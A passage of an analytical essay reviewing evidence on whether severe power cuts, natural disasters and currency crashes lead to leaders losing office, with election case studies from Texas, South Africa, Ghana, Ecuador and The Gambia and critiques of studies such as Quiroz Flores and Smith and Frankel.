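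The calculation is sound, but the sample is a weak basis for conclusions for several reasons. One is that leaders often lose office anyway. At the average rate of 13% a year for regular departures, the chance that all 34 leaders were still in office a year later is below 1%. "No government fell" can therefore only mean that no government fell because of its blackout, which someone has to judge case by case.

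Counting only coups, uprisings and other irregular removals avoids some of this difficulty, but the sample of 34 long blackouts is then too small to rule out even a large increase in risk. The average risk of irregular removal is about 0.6% over three months. If blackouts had no effect, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no irregular removals within three months of the 34 blackouts. If blackouts tripled the risk, the chance would still be 54%. Ruling out a tripled risk would take about 170 long blackouts with no irregular removals in the three months after them.

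The 34 cases are also unlikely to be independent or comparable. Several storms may have hit the same country, and a storm that blacks out one region of a rich democracy poses little threat to its national government. Pooling it with a nationwide failure in a fragile state gives an average that describes neither. The list leaves out chronic shortages because the 100-hour threshold excludes four-hour power cuts, even if there are a thousand of them.

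Deciding how long to follow each government is also difficult, as Puerto Rico shows. Hurricane Maria struck the island in September 2017, too late for the list. Rhodium Group (2018), a research firm, estimated that the storm had caused 3.4 billion customer-hours of lost electricity by spring 2018. At two or three people per customer, that is about 280 million to 425 million person-days, or 40% to 60% of the total in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. Most of the loss was in Puerto Rico, which had just over three million people.

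Governor Ricardo Rosselló stayed in office through all of this but resigned in August 2019, after mass protests over leaked messages in which he and his aides insulted opponents and one of them joked about the storm's dead. Researchers could reasonably count this as a fall if they followed governments for two years, but not if they stopped after three months.

### Who gets the blame

Voters can also punish a government for a blackout at the next election, depending on whom they hold responsible. Political scientists call this retrospective voting, in which voters reward or punish incumbents for past conditions.

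California provided a good test in October 2019, when the private utility Pacific Gas and Electric deliberately cut power to large parts of Northern California to keep its lines from starting wildfires in high winds. The first shutoff affected more than 730,000 customers, and two at the end of the month affected 941,000.

Researchers wrote to 15,000 addresses in and around the outage zones and received 911 responses. In the outage zones, 44% of respondents had lost power for three or more days. The researchers compared 338 people who had lost power with 195 otherwise similar people who had not.

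The people who had lost power were angrier with the utility. Among them, 44% completely distrusted it, compared with 32% of the others, and 73% held it completely responsible for the shutoffs, compared with 64%. But their approval of President Trump, Governor Gavin Newsom and local officials was no different. In answer to an open question about why the power had gone off, 53% mentioned the weather, 28% mentioned negligence or corruption at the utility, and only 1% mentioned negligence or corruption in government.

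The shutoffs had a larger effect on what people planned to buy. Those who had lost power were 24 percentage points more likely to plan to install a backup generator. People who can buy their way out of a problem have less reason to protest about it. In poorer countries few people can do this, and those who can may also suffer fewer cuts. *Power cuts in Africa disproportionately hurt the poor* (Aidoo and Briggs, 2020) reports that cuts in Accra fell more often on poorer people, who were less able to cope with them. The people whose support an autocrat needs most are likely to be among the last to lose electricity.

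Only about 5% of the people contacted for the California survey replied, and a comparison of 533 people could easily miss an effect of a few points. Independent voters who lost power seemed to think less of Newsom, but the difference was not statistically significant. The shutoffs were also planned for safety reasons and carried out by a private company that Californians already disliked. Politicians can't shift blame as easily where the state owns the utility, as in South Africa or The Gambia.

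### Elections after severe power cuts

Five elections held after severe power cuts show how varied the results can be.

| Place | Power cuts | Vote | Result for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rolling cuts, worst in 2014–15 | December 2016 | President John Mahama lost, 44% to 54% |
| Texas | Several days, February 2021 | November 2022 | Governor Greg Abbott won, 55% to 44% |
| South Africa | Over ten hours a day in early 2023 | May 2024 | Ruling party lost its majority but kept the presidency |
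| Ecuador | Up to 14 hours a day in late 2024 | April 2025 | President Daniel Noboa won, 56% to 44% |
| The Gambia | Up to 48 hours at a time, September 2026 | December 2026 | President Adama Barrow won with about 39% |

Only one of the five incumbents lost office. All five were prominent cases where power cuts had become a political issue, so they are more likely to overstate the usual effect than understate it. In each case, something else could explain much of the result.

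#### Texas

The most severe single event was Winter Storm Uri in Texas in February 2021. It left close to 4.5 million homes and businesses without power at its peak, and the official death count is 246. Stipes reports in *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans* that, in a University of Houston survey, 69% of residents served by the main state grid had lost power, for 42 hours on average, and 49% had lost running water.

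Texans were furious, mostly with the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). In a March 2021 poll of 1,200 registered voters, only 8% approved of ERCOT's handling of the storm and 72% disapproved, according to UT Austin News' *Texans Blame Variety of Factors for Severity of Winter Storm* (2021). For Abbott, 41% approved and 45% disapproved, a mediocre rating but not a disastrous one. In a poll of Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, 52% mainly blamed ERCOT and 13% mainly blamed Abbott, according to the San Antonio Report. Abbott appoints the state commissioners who oversee ERCOT, and all three resigned within weeks of the storm.

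By the following winter the state had passed new laws to protect the grid, but Texans were divided over whether these would keep the power on in another big freeze, according to the University of Houston's *New UH Survey Finds Last Year’s Winter Storm Still Lingers* (2022).

In *Grid politics haven't affected Texas elections*, Henson and Blank (2024) reviewed three years of polling and found that voters persistently lacked confidence in what state leaders had done about the grid. In August 2022, 39% trusted Abbott more on the grid and 38% trusted his Democratic opponent, Beto O'Rourke, who had campaigned on the issue. Three months later Abbott won by 11 points, so many voters must have had doubts about him on the grid and voted for him anyway. Henson and Blank say a Democratic president, rising prices and immigration hurt the Democrats that year.

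Abbott lost the November 2026 election to Gina Hinojosa, the first Democrat to win the governorship since 1990, according to AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). Henson and Blank had called the grid a latent weakness for Republicans, so the grid may have played some part. But the storm had happened almost six years earlier, Abbott had won an election in between, and a Republican was in the White House, which usually hurts Republicans in midterm elections. The 2022 election is a better test of the storm's effect, and the storm was at most a small part of what voters cared about then.

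#### Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off electricity and communications across Spain at midday (García Rábade, 2026, *A de apagón*). It lasted less than a day, and there were no riots.

Spain did not hold a general election until 29 November 2026, and by then voters had many other things to consider. In a June 2026 poll that followed new corruption scandals, the governing Socialist party was down almost a point in a month (Ríos, *PP amplía ventaja sobre PSOE y Vox deja de ser el favorito*, 2026). In the first polls after a train accident at Urda that autumn, the Socialists stopped gaining and the two main right-wing parties rose, according to El Plural's *Las primeras encuestas tras el accidente de Urda frenan al PSOE* (2026).

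The Socialists were rising again in the last week before the election when Spanish law allows new polls. The polling average still gave the right-wing parties more than 190 seats, at least 15 above an absolute majority (Sánchez, Díez and Jara, 2026, *Qué decía la media de las encuestas antes del apagón*). Nobody could isolate the effect of a one-day blackout 19 months earlier in a campaign like this.

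Portugal is a better test because it lost power in the same blackout and voted only three weeks later, on 18 May 2025. The blackout did not bring down Prime Minister Luís Montenegro, whose coalition gained seats. But the failure had started in Spain, so the Portuguese had little reason to blame their own government, and the campaign was mostly about other things, including Montenegro's family business.

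#### South Africa

In May 2024, the African National Congress (ANC) lost the majority with which it had governed South Africa since 1994, as its share of the vote fell from 57.5% to 40.2%. Harvard International Review's *Power-Hungry* attributes the change to growing public dissatisfaction with the ANC's handling of electricity.

A poll from the previous year seems to support this. In March 2023, 24% of ANC supporters told the Social Research Foundation that they would stop voting for the party if it did not fix the power crisis, and another 41% were reconsidering, according to Bloomberg's *Blackouts may cause South Africa’s ANC to lose 24% of its voters* (2023). Cutting the party's 2019 vote share by 24% gives almost 44%, not far above the actual result.

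The match is probably a coincidence. The supporters' threat was conditional on the cuts continuing, and the cuts stopped before the election. Load-shedding reached record levels in 2023 and went on into early 2024, but by early May the country was in its fourth week without cuts, the longest run in over two years (Burkhardt, 2024, *Scepticism abounds as load shedding reprieve continues*). There were still no cuts when people voted on 29 May. President Cyril Ramaphosa denied that the pause had anything to do with the election (TechCentral, 2024, *Load shedding respite is no political ploy*).

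A new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), also took 14.58% of the vote. Former president Jacob Zuma had launched it only six months before the election, and most of its votes came from his home province of KwaZulu-Natal. An analysis published by Wits University in Johannesburg tried to separate Zuma's effect from general discontent by looking at voting districts where newcomer parties had not cut into the ANC's support. The ANC's share in those districts fell by 6.3 points on average, about a third of its national loss.

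Those 6.3 points cover every ordinary grievance, including unemployment, corruption and power cuts. But the party could have lost more than that to load-shedding, since anger about electricity may also have pushed some voters towards MK.

Researchers could in principle get a better estimate by comparing how much the ANC's vote changed between 2019 and 2024 on each side of the boundary inside Cape Town. But the result might not apply to the rest of South Africa, because the ANC is weak in the city and the opposition Democratic Alliance, which runs it, took credit for the city's milder power cuts. In any case, Ramaphosa formed a coalition and remained president.

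#### Ghana

Ghanaians call their power cuts "dumsor", from the Twi words for "off" and "on". President Mahama's defeat in 2016 is the clearest of the five cases in which an incumbent lost office after chronic cuts. The worst of the cuts were over by then, but the economy was weak and the government had gone to the International Monetary Fund for a loan.

Some of the economic trouble came from the power cuts, so the economy can't be treated as a separate explanation and subtracted. In early 2015 factories were slowing production, shops were spending more on diesel for their generators, and the government had cut its growth forecast to 3.9%, the lowest since 1994. A statistical analysis that held the economy constant would leave out the votes Mahama lost because dumsor had made people poorer, while one that ignored the economy would attribute to dumsor the effects of troubles that had other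 causes.

Comparisons between neighbourhoods can also mislead, because governments and utilities decide where the power goes off. *Political Favoritism and the Targeting of Power Outages* (Min, 2019) studies Ghana with this in mind. If officials protect districts that support them, the districts with the most outages will also have the most opposition voters, even if no one changes their vote because of a power cut. Poverty creates a similar false pattern, since Accra's poorer areas had more cuts and poorer people may vote differently for other reasons.

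Min also argues that the electoral reward for providing a service depends on how good it was before. If so, voters who expect reliable power might punish a government more for outages than voters who are used to them. An attack on a reliable grid could then lose a government more votes than the same number of hours of load-shedding in Accra. Texas voters' mild reaction in the 2022 election is evidence against this, although their outage lasted days and dumsor lasted years.

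#### Ecuador

In late 2024 the worst drought in 61 years drained the reservoirs that supply more than 70% of Ecuador's electricity. The resulting blackouts slowed the economy and added to fears about gang violence. Before Ecuador's presidential run-off, Bosworth wrote in *Blackouts Are Casting a Shadow on Key Latin American Elections* that President Noboa could face a backlash, as could the presidents of Chile, Honduras and Argentina, which had all just had major outages.

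Election results did not track the severity of the blackouts. Ecuador had by far the worst, yet Noboa won the runoff comfortably after a nearly tied first round. Javier Milei's party won Argentina's midterm elections that October. The governing parties lost presidential elections in Chile and Honduras, where the blackouts had lasted about a day or less and voters were worried about other issues, such as crime.

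Noboa had several advantages. Rain had refilled the reservoirs, and the cuts had ended months before the run-off. He had been president only since November 2023, so he could blame the drought and earlier governments' failure to invest. His opponent, Luisa González, belonged to the movement of former president Rafael Correa, whose government had commissioned some of the country's troubled hydroelectric projects. His win suggests that voters can forgive very long power cuts if the cause looks natural and the cuts have ended, but security was the main campaign issue and could have decided the result on its own.

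#### The Gambia

Barrow had less time for voters to forget. In June 2026 he told a rally that the technical faults behind recent outages had been fixed and that Gambians had more electricity than at any time since independence, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The September protests followed less than three months later. He then declared the crisis a national emergency and promised a 24-megawatt generator by the end of October, according to allAfrica's *Gambia Blackouts Trigger Protests Ahead of December Election* (2026).

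On 5 December Barrow won a third term with about 39% of the vote, against about 34% for his main rival, Ousainou Darboe, according to ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia’s election* (2026). Barrow's share was down about 14 points from 53% in 2021. The blackouts probably caused some of that loss, but voters were also unhappy about food prices and youth unemployment, and Barrow was seeking a third term after promising to introduce a limit of two.

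Electricity may even have won Barrow some votes. He campaigned on new roads and wider access to power (Reuters, *Gambia’s Barrow holds off six challengers to win third term as president*, 2026). Villagers who got electricity for the first time under Barrow could be grateful for it, even though people in Banjul who had been connected for decades were angry about the cuts. In Brazil, a rural electrification programme won the governing party votes, but only several years after it began.

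The Gambia's voting system also helped Barrow. About 61% of voters chose someone else, but they split between six challengers, and the third-placed candidate took more than 13%. There is no run-off, so Barrow needed only more votes than any one rival. In a second round he would have faced Darboe alone, and the same amount of anger could have removed him.

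## Do natural disasters bring leaders down?

The political damage from a power cut is hard to measure, partly because bad governments cause so many power cuts. Natural disasters largely avoid this problem because their timing has little to do with how popular or competent a government is. They also resemble an attack on infrastructure, because they knock out power, water, roads and telephones with little warning and then test how well the government responds. They have been studied more than any other close substitute for a sudden attack.

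The hazard is random, but the damage depends on building codes, warnings and rescue services. In January 2010 an earthquake killed more than 222,500 people in Haiti. Six weeks later, an earthquake that released about 500 times as much energy killed roughly 500 people in Chile.

Researchers have to choose between measuring a disaster's physical strength and measuring its death toll. Rainfall and ground movement are close to random, but a heavy storm may harm nobody. Death tolls measure the harm directly, but they also reflect the quality of the government. Many disagreements between studies come from this choice.

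### Deaths in democracies, crowds in autocracies

*Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2013) uses selectorate theory to predict how disasters affect different kinds of leader. Because protection from disasters is a public good, the theory predicts that voters in a democracy will punish the government if an earthquake kills many people, but not for the earthquake itself. If a leader needs only a small coalition to stay in power, deaths outside that coalition should matter much less.

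The disaster itself could still endanger such a leader, because it brings angry people together. In a dictatorship, people willing to protest may never hear about a protest, and most don't want to be among the first to turn up. In a camp of homeless survivors, word spreads easily and a crowd has already gathered. The police may also be too busy or too badly hit by the disaster to stop a protest.

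Burma's military rulers seem to have seen gatherings of disaster survivors as a threat. Within a week of Cyclone Nargis in 2008, the army began forcing survivors out of camps, schools and monasteries. Quiroz Flores and Smith explain this by saying that "dead people cannot revolt." They also contrast the Chinese government's large relief effort after the 2008 earthquake in politically important Sichuan with its half-hearted one after the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai.

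To test the theory, they combined the Archigos data on leaders with EM-DAT, an international disaster database. EM-DAT includes an event if it killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or prompted a state of emergency or a call for international help. They followed 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 with a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a leader still in office will lose it. They also controlled for income, growth, population and the leader's age.

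The published coefficients imply the following changes in a leader's risk of losing office, compared with a year without disasters. Only about one country in ten has five or more disasters in a year.

| Disasters in the year | Deaths | Smallest coalition | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +21% | −7% |
| 5 | 100 | +26% | +30% |
| 5 | 1,000 | +28% | +53% |
| 5 | 10,000 | +31% | +80% |

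In the smallest coalitions, the disasters themselves account for most of the extra risk, and the effect of deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. In the largest coalitions, deaths account for all of the extra risk. This fits the theory well, but several of the numbers are less reliable than they look.

The benefit to democratic leaders in the top row hardly exists in practice, because two deaths are enough to cancel it in the model and a year with five disasters will rarely have fewer. The model also uses the logarithm of deaths, so the first hundred deaths add as much risk as the next 9,900. That may be realistic for a small country, but a hundred disaster deaths in a year is ordinary in the United States.

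The bottom row is mostly extrapolation. Disasters killed 10,000 people in only about 0.2% of democratic country-years, so the near doubling of risk is based on very few cases. A government that let so many people die was probably failing in other ways too, and voters may have removed it for those failures.

The model also assumes that the effects change linearly with coalition size, so it cannot show whether anocracies, which fall in the middle, are unusually fragile.

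The effects on protest were small. In the most autocratic countries, each additional disaster raised the number of anti-government demonstrations by about 2%. In democracies, disaster deaths increased protest in some versions of the analysis, but not in those that modelled the number of demonstrations directly.

### Elections and rainfall

Quiroz Flores and Smith used Archigos data on when leaders left office and did not separate election defeats from coups. *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover* (Ahlerup 2013) looked only at elections. It checked whether the ideology of the president's party changed in 212 competitive presidential elections in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007, which happened in 34% of them.

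Ahlerup found that each extra disaster in the election year raised the chance of a change in power by about three percentage points. The effect was much weaker in highly democratic countries and absent where several parties governed together, perhaps because voters could not tell which party to blame. This agrees with Quiroz Flores and Smith's finding that a disaster's occurrence alone does little harm to leaders of full democracies. The governments at risk were those in less democratic countries that held competitive elections.

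Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and landslides had the strongest effect. Governments changed in 46% of the elections held in years with such a disaster, compared with 32% of other elections. Floods and storms had no clear effect.

To check that earthquakes were the cause, Ahlerup used seismic records to predict which countries would suffer a disaster, because seismic activity doesn't depend on who is in power. In a second check, earthquakes in the year before or after an election had no effect on it.

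Ahlerup estimates, however, that at least one such disaster raises the chance of a change of government by about 85 percentage points. That can't be the typical effect, because governments without such a disaster already changed 32% of the time and the total would exceed 100%. The direction of his result is more believable than its size. Only 33 of the elections were in a year with such a disaster, which is probably too few for a reliable estimate. He also counted disasters by calendar year, so some may have struck after the vote.

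*Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, by Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues, uses weather records instead of disaster databases to measure drought and extreme rainfall for every country from 1950 to 2010. Disaster databases depend on what governments, aid agencies and journalists report, and open countries report more.

They also separated regular exits, such as losing an election, from irregular ones, such as a coup. A leader who leaves office one way can no longer leave another way, so they used a competing-risks model, which estimates the chance of each kind of exit while allowing for the others.

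Drought had no significant effect, possibly because it develops slowly and people have time to adapt. Heavy rain had an effect, but only outside full democracies. In the model, a fully autocratic leader has a 9.6% chance of leaving by regular means within four years in a low-rainfall country and a 20.4% chance in a high-rainfall one. For a fully democratic leader, the chance is practically the same with low rainfall (62.4%) and high rainfall (60.6%).

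Rainfall may not explain all of the doubling for autocrats. The figure compares low rainfall with high rainfall across the whole world, and the model does not control for fixed differences between countries. Some of the driest countries are Gulf monarchies, whose kings usually rule until they die, and that alone would make dry autocracies look stable. Smirnov and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how far each year's rain departed from the country's own average, so the effect is probably real, but the headline figures come from the cruder worldwide comparison.

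The researchers found no significant effect on coups, uprisings or other irregular removals. Their data included only 251 irregular exits, compared with 981 regular ones, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They explain the regular exits by arguing that an autocratic elite under pressure replaces its leader by its own rules to avoid something worse. If so, a flood may lead to a dictator's removal but leave his party or junta in power.

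Leaders of rich countries were no less likely to lose office after heavy rain than leaders of poor ones, once the researchers controlled for how democratic each country was.

### Do voters punish the disaster or the response?

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish leaders even for events outside the leaders' control. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November. They also estimate that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes in 2000 because of drought and excessive rain. If Achen and Bartels are right, a government could lose votes over an attack on the power grid despite preparing well and responding perfectly.

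Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall disputed the shark example. They collected records of fatal shark attacks in the United States back to 1872 and found little evidence that such attacks affect presidential elections in general. The New Jersey result also weakened when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways. The most memorable case for blind punishment now looks like a coincidence, though this does not refute the claim about drought and rain.

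There is better evidence that voters respond to what governments do after a disaster. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded eastern Germany five weeks before a national election, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government quickly sent large amounts of aid. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that this won his Social Democrats seven percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009. The Social Democrats finished only about 6,000 votes ahead of their main rivals nationwide in 2002, so the flood may well have decided which party came first.

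In the United States, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although by the researchers' estimate each dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage. Politicians therefore have a reason to wait for a disaster and then spend generously on relief. Quiroz Flores and Smith argue, however, that democratic leaders have good reason to prepare, because they can lose office when people die. Both could be right if voters ignore flood defences but notice when a lack of them gets people killed.

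Aid is an imperfect measure of how well a government responds, however, because politicians can send more of it to places where they need votes. One study of Florida hurricanes found that storm strength explained only about half of the variation in relief. Floods in Colombia in 2010 and 2011 helped mayors from the governing party, apparently because the relief money let them buy votes.

Livert, Weaver and Bordón (2023), in *Rewarding Performance in Disaster Response*, tried to avoid this problem by studying Chile and Peru, where the national government pays for most reconstruction and mayors have to spend the money. They could therefore measure mayors' performance by how well they spent the funds rather than how much arrived. Between 2007 and 2016, voters in both countries rewarded mayors who handled disasters well. This is more striking in Peru, where voters often throw out mayors who have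 performed well.

According to Livert and colleagues, studies that look only at the disaster variously find that incumbents gain votes, lose votes, or see no change. The results are more consistent when researchers measure the response. For a blackout, this would mean that votes depend less on the failure than on how quickly the power comes back and who brings water in the meantime.

### Regimes after disasters

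Disasters have occasionally helped break up a state. In November 1970 the Bhola cyclone killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people in East Pakistan, and the central government in West Pakistan did little for the survivors. In an election weeks later, the eastern regionalist party won almost every seat in the east. War followed, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh in 1971. But the east had resented rule from the west for years, and the election had been scheduled before the cyclone, so the cyclone was at most a powerful trigger.

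Other authoritarian governments have come under pressure after disasters but survived. After an earthquake killed thousands in Mexico in 1985, the ruling party had to tolerate opposition groups that were helping with the recovery, but it kept the presidency until 2000. In Guatemala, an earthquake in 1976 led to a wave of community organising, and the state responded with violence.

*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) looks for an average pattern across 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. It uses expert ratings from V-Dem, a project that scores many aspects of democracy separately, and compares each country with itself over time while allowing for worldwide trends.

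In years with at least one disaster, freedom of expression and civil society participation were each about 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Elections improved less clearly. The gains shrank over time and were gone after three or four years. The researchers do not conclude from this that countries moved towards regime change. They think disasters give journalists something to investigate and volunteers something to do, at a time when suppressing them would look especially bad.

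A change of 0.02 is tiny, and some of it may come from how countries report disasters. A country that relaxes censorship will probably report more floods, which would make floods appear to cause press freedom. Rydén and colleagues counted events instead of deaths to reduce political influence on their measure, but this bias can still affect the count.

Earthquakes seem to push in the same direction. *The Shocking Origins of Political Transitions* (Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues, 2015) studied 160 countries from 1950 to 2007 and used the strength of the shaking to isolate the effect of deaths. An earthquake that killed one person in every thousand raised a country's democracy score by about 1.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10. In a country of 50 million, that would mean 50,000 deaths, and the gain would still be too small to count as a change of regime. Rebuilding also raised incomes, which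 partly offset the gain, perhaps because people with more to lose are less inclined to challenge their rulers.

Three of the same economists, Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, later found the opposite pattern for storms. Their 2022 paper, *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries that storms hit with ones they missed between 1950 and 2020. Storm paths depend on winds and sea temperatures, so politicians can't foresee which year will be bad. On most islands a large storm also affects nearly everyone, whereas a hurricane in the United States leaves most of the country untouched.

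In the year after a storm, an island's democracy score fell by 4.25%. The researchers found no such fall in landlocked countries or in coastal ones with land borders. They explain the decline on islands with a two-step game. The government decides whether to give relief and whether to tighten its control, and the public then decides whether to revolt. In the game's only equilibrium, the government does both and the public does not revolt, because people receiving food and shelter have less reason to.

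Rafael Trujillo is their model case. He had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month in 1930 when a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the capital. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and gave him sweeping powers to raise and distribute relief. He had silenced all open opposition by 1934 and dominated the country until his assassination in 1961.

International disaster aid may help pay for such bargains. According to Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations*, the decline in democracy was associated with disaster aid but not with ordinary development aid. Donors often tie development aid to democratic commitments, while governments can spend disaster aid much more freely.

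The storm effect is also small, less than one point on the same 21-point scale. Islands scored about 4.7 on average both in years after a storm and in other years, so the fall appears only after adjusting for country differences and long-run trends. The sample leaves out the smallest islands as well as Australia and Indonesia.

The two sets of results can both be right, because a country can have livelier newspapers and a stronger president at the same time. Both sets are averages of small changes, and the typical regime survives in each.

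### Counting riots and wars

Estimates of how often disasters lead to unrest vary widely. Small Wars Journal reports that loss data from the reinsurer Swiss Re contain no cases outside the United States of civil unrest resulting from a natural disaster. A study of 92 large floods in Africa, Asia and the Middle East between 2015 and 2018 found flood-related political unrest within two months of 22 of them (24%). A researcher told the Illinois News Bureau that about 15% of disasters led to significant unrest.

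These figures measure different things. Insurers' data, like the American database that Johansmeyer used, miss protests that cause no insured damage. The flood researchers used a database built from reports of individual protests and riots, which includes much smaller events. They also looked only at large floods in three regions where protests over services are common. The percentage rises when a study counts smaller incidents of unrest, includes only larger disasters, or tracks unrest for longer after each one.

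Many episodes of unrest can still pose little danger to a government. The researcher in the Illinois interview said that short-lived unrest starts fairly easily after disasters but rarely grows into sustained violence. People may have courts or elections to turn to, or they may lack the networks to keep a movement going.

*Disasters and political unrest* (Drury and Olson, 1998) was an early attempt to explain why some disasters lead to more unrest than others, using data from 1966 to 1980. In its model, more severe disasters lead to more unrest, while economic development, income equality and repression all reduce it. So a quiet aftermath could mean that the government helped people or that it frightened them.

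Researchers disagree more sharply about whether disasters make civil war more likely. Philip Nel and Marjolein Righarts studied 187 countries and territories from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that disasters raise the risk of violent civil conflict. The risk was greatest in poorer countries with high inequality, slow growth and a mixed political regime. Rune Slettebak later found that countries hit by storms, floods, droughts and other climate-related disasters had a lower risk of civil war, and suggested that people tend to unite in adversity.

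The disagreement is partly about definitions. Nel and Righarts included earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, which Slettebak left out, and they found different dynamics for minor and major conflicts. A disaster could plausibly cause local clashes over relief supplies while making a full rebellion harder, because rebels also need food and recruits.

More recent work tends to support Nel and Righarts but does not settle the matter. Canavan and Ide's *Contention, Cooperation, and Context* (2024) surveyed the peer-reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 78% reported some effect of disasters on conflict and 55% reported an increase, with the strongest support for low-intensity conflict. However, many of the studies use the same databases, so their findings are not independent, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

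### From disasters to deliberate outages

Of the evidence on disasters, the findings about voters probably apply best to attacks on infrastructure. People without electricity can see whether repair crews, water trucks and compensation arrive, just as flood victims can. A democratic government that restores power quickly might even gain votes from an attack, but if Healy and Malhotra are right, it would gain few by protecting the grid beforehand.

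A blackout would also usually kill far fewer people than the disasters that endanger democratic leaders. Suppose disasters normally kill 100 people a year in some democracy, and an attack causes a blackout that kills another 246, the official toll of the 2021 winter storm in Texas. The estimates by Quiroz Flores and Smith imply that the leader's risk of losing office would rise by about 9%, for example from 13% a year to about 14%. An outage that killed 10,000 people would raise that risk to about 18%, so the leader would still probably stay in office that year.

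The comparison is weaker for autocracies, because disasters seem to threaten autocrats by gathering survivors in one place. A blackout leaves most people at home and may cut the phones they would use to organise, which makes protest harder. But it also hampers the police, whose cameras and radios need power, which makes protest easier. No disaster study separates these effects.

Most disasters also devastate one region while the rest of the country carries on, whereas the attacks described in the most alarming warnings would reach the capital and soldiers' families. Quiroz Flores and Smith expect protest to be more likely when a disaster hits a capital or another big city, so most disaster data may understate the danger of a national outage. Storms on small islands come closest to hitting a whole country at once, and rulers there emerged slightly stronger. Rahman and colleagues considered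 whether coups explained the change in regimes and ruled that out. But outside aid helped those rulers, and a government under cyberattack might receive less.

Disasters are useful to researchers because their timing is random, but an attacker can choose when to strike. A hostile state could wait for the week of a disputed election, and the average effect of disasters would then understate the effect of an attack. But an earthquake can leave people homeless for years, which gives grievances time to grow. The earthquake that destroyed Managua in 1972 contributed to the fall of Nicaragua's ruling Somoza family in 1979. Most outages end within days, so anger has less time to build unless the attackers have destroyed equipment that takes months to replace.

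A government may also respond differently to an outage if it treats it as an attack rather than an accident. Rydén and colleagues found that democracy scores tended to rise after states of emergency declared for natural disasters and fall after those declared for armed conflict or mass protest. They found no effect for emergencies declared over terrorist attacks. An attack on a power grid could fall into any of these categories, depending on who carried it out and whom the government uses its emergency powers against.

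## Do currency crashes bring leaders down?

A currency crash affects almost everyone in a country at once, just as the attacks described in the most alarming warnings would. Imported food, fuel and medicine become expensive or disappear from shops, and the damage can last for years. Economists have also counted how often leaders lose office after crashes, but few such counts exist for blackouts.

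### The odds after a crash

In 1971, the economist Richard Cooper made the first count of how often governments fall after a devaluation. He found that nearly 30% of governments in developing countries fell within 12 months, compared with 14% of a control group. *Exchange Rate Shocks and Election Outcomes* (Uysal 2022) reports that this was seven governments out of 24, so the rate would have been 21% if two fewer had fallen.

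Frankel (2005), in *Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries*, repeated Cooper's exercise with far more data. Cooper had counted any devaluation of more than 10%, but falls of that size had since become common, so Frankel required a fall of at least 25% over 12 months. The fall also had to be at least ten percentage points larger than in the previous 12 months, and to come at least three years after the country's last crash. He found 188 such crashes in 103 developing countries between 1971 and 2003, or roughly one per country every 18 years.

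His main finding is that a leader is "almost twice as likely" to lose office in the six months after a crash, though the underlying percentages are less dramatic.

| Count | Lost office after a crash | Lost office in other periods | Extra leaders lost per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, 12 months | nearly 30% | 14% | about 15 |
| Frankel, 6 months, all countries | 19.1% | 11.6% | 7.5 |
| Frankel, 6 months, only countries that had a crash | 22.0% | 11.5% | 10.5 |
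| Frankel, 12 months, all countries | 27.1% | 20.5% | 6.6 |
| Frankel, 12 months, only countries that had a crash | 29.1% | 21.4% | 7.7 |

On the main measure, 36 leaders lost office within six months of a currency crash, out of 189 crashes. About 22 would have lost office anyway, which leaves roughly 14 extra departures in 33 years. Four out of five leaders were still in office six months after the crash.

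The 12-month rows contain no more extra departures than the six-month rows, so the added danger seems to pass quickly. About 10% of the leaders still in office after six months lost office in the next six, which is no more than usual. The 12-month difference for all countries could also be due to chance, which would produce a difference this large about 13% of the time.

The increase in risk was clearest in middle-income countries, where 22% of leaders lost office within six months of a crash, compared with 11.5% in other periods. The increase in poor countries was too small to distinguish from chance. No rich country in the sample had a crash, so the study offers no evidence about them.

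Frankel found that presidents lost office more often than prime ministers after a currency crash. Within six months, 25 of 95 leaders in presidential democracies had lost office (26%), compared with one of 21 in parliamentary democracies (5%) and ten of 73 in non-democracies (14%). He had expected prime ministers to be more exposed, because in any given year a president may have no election scheduled, or a term limit may rule out running again.

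Autocrats rarely leave office in normal times. In Burke's data, autocracies change leader about once a decade, which is roughly a 5% chance in any six months, so the 14% rate for non-democracies after a crash would be nearly three times as high. The comparison is rough, because it rests on ten departures and the two datasets define leaders differently, but it doesn't support the idea that crashes pose no threat to dictators.

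### Which departures did a crash cause?

Frankel also examined 24 of the crashes to see whether leaders were hurt by having promised not to devalue. The leader left office within a year in four of the six countries where officials had made such a promise, and in seven of the 18 where they had not. The sample is tiny, but the list of 11 departures is useful because it gives dates.

A crash cannot explain at least five of these leadership changes. Mexico appears twice, for 1976 and 1982, but its presidents serve a single six-year term and both left on schedule. In 1976 voters had chosen the next president two months before the crash. In Argentina, the new president took office on 2 January 2002 and ended the peso's link to the dollar a few days later. In Sierra Leone, a West African force had driven out a military junta and restored the elected president. Syria is listed for 1988, in the middle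 of Hafez al-Assad's 29-year rule, so only the prime minister can have changed.

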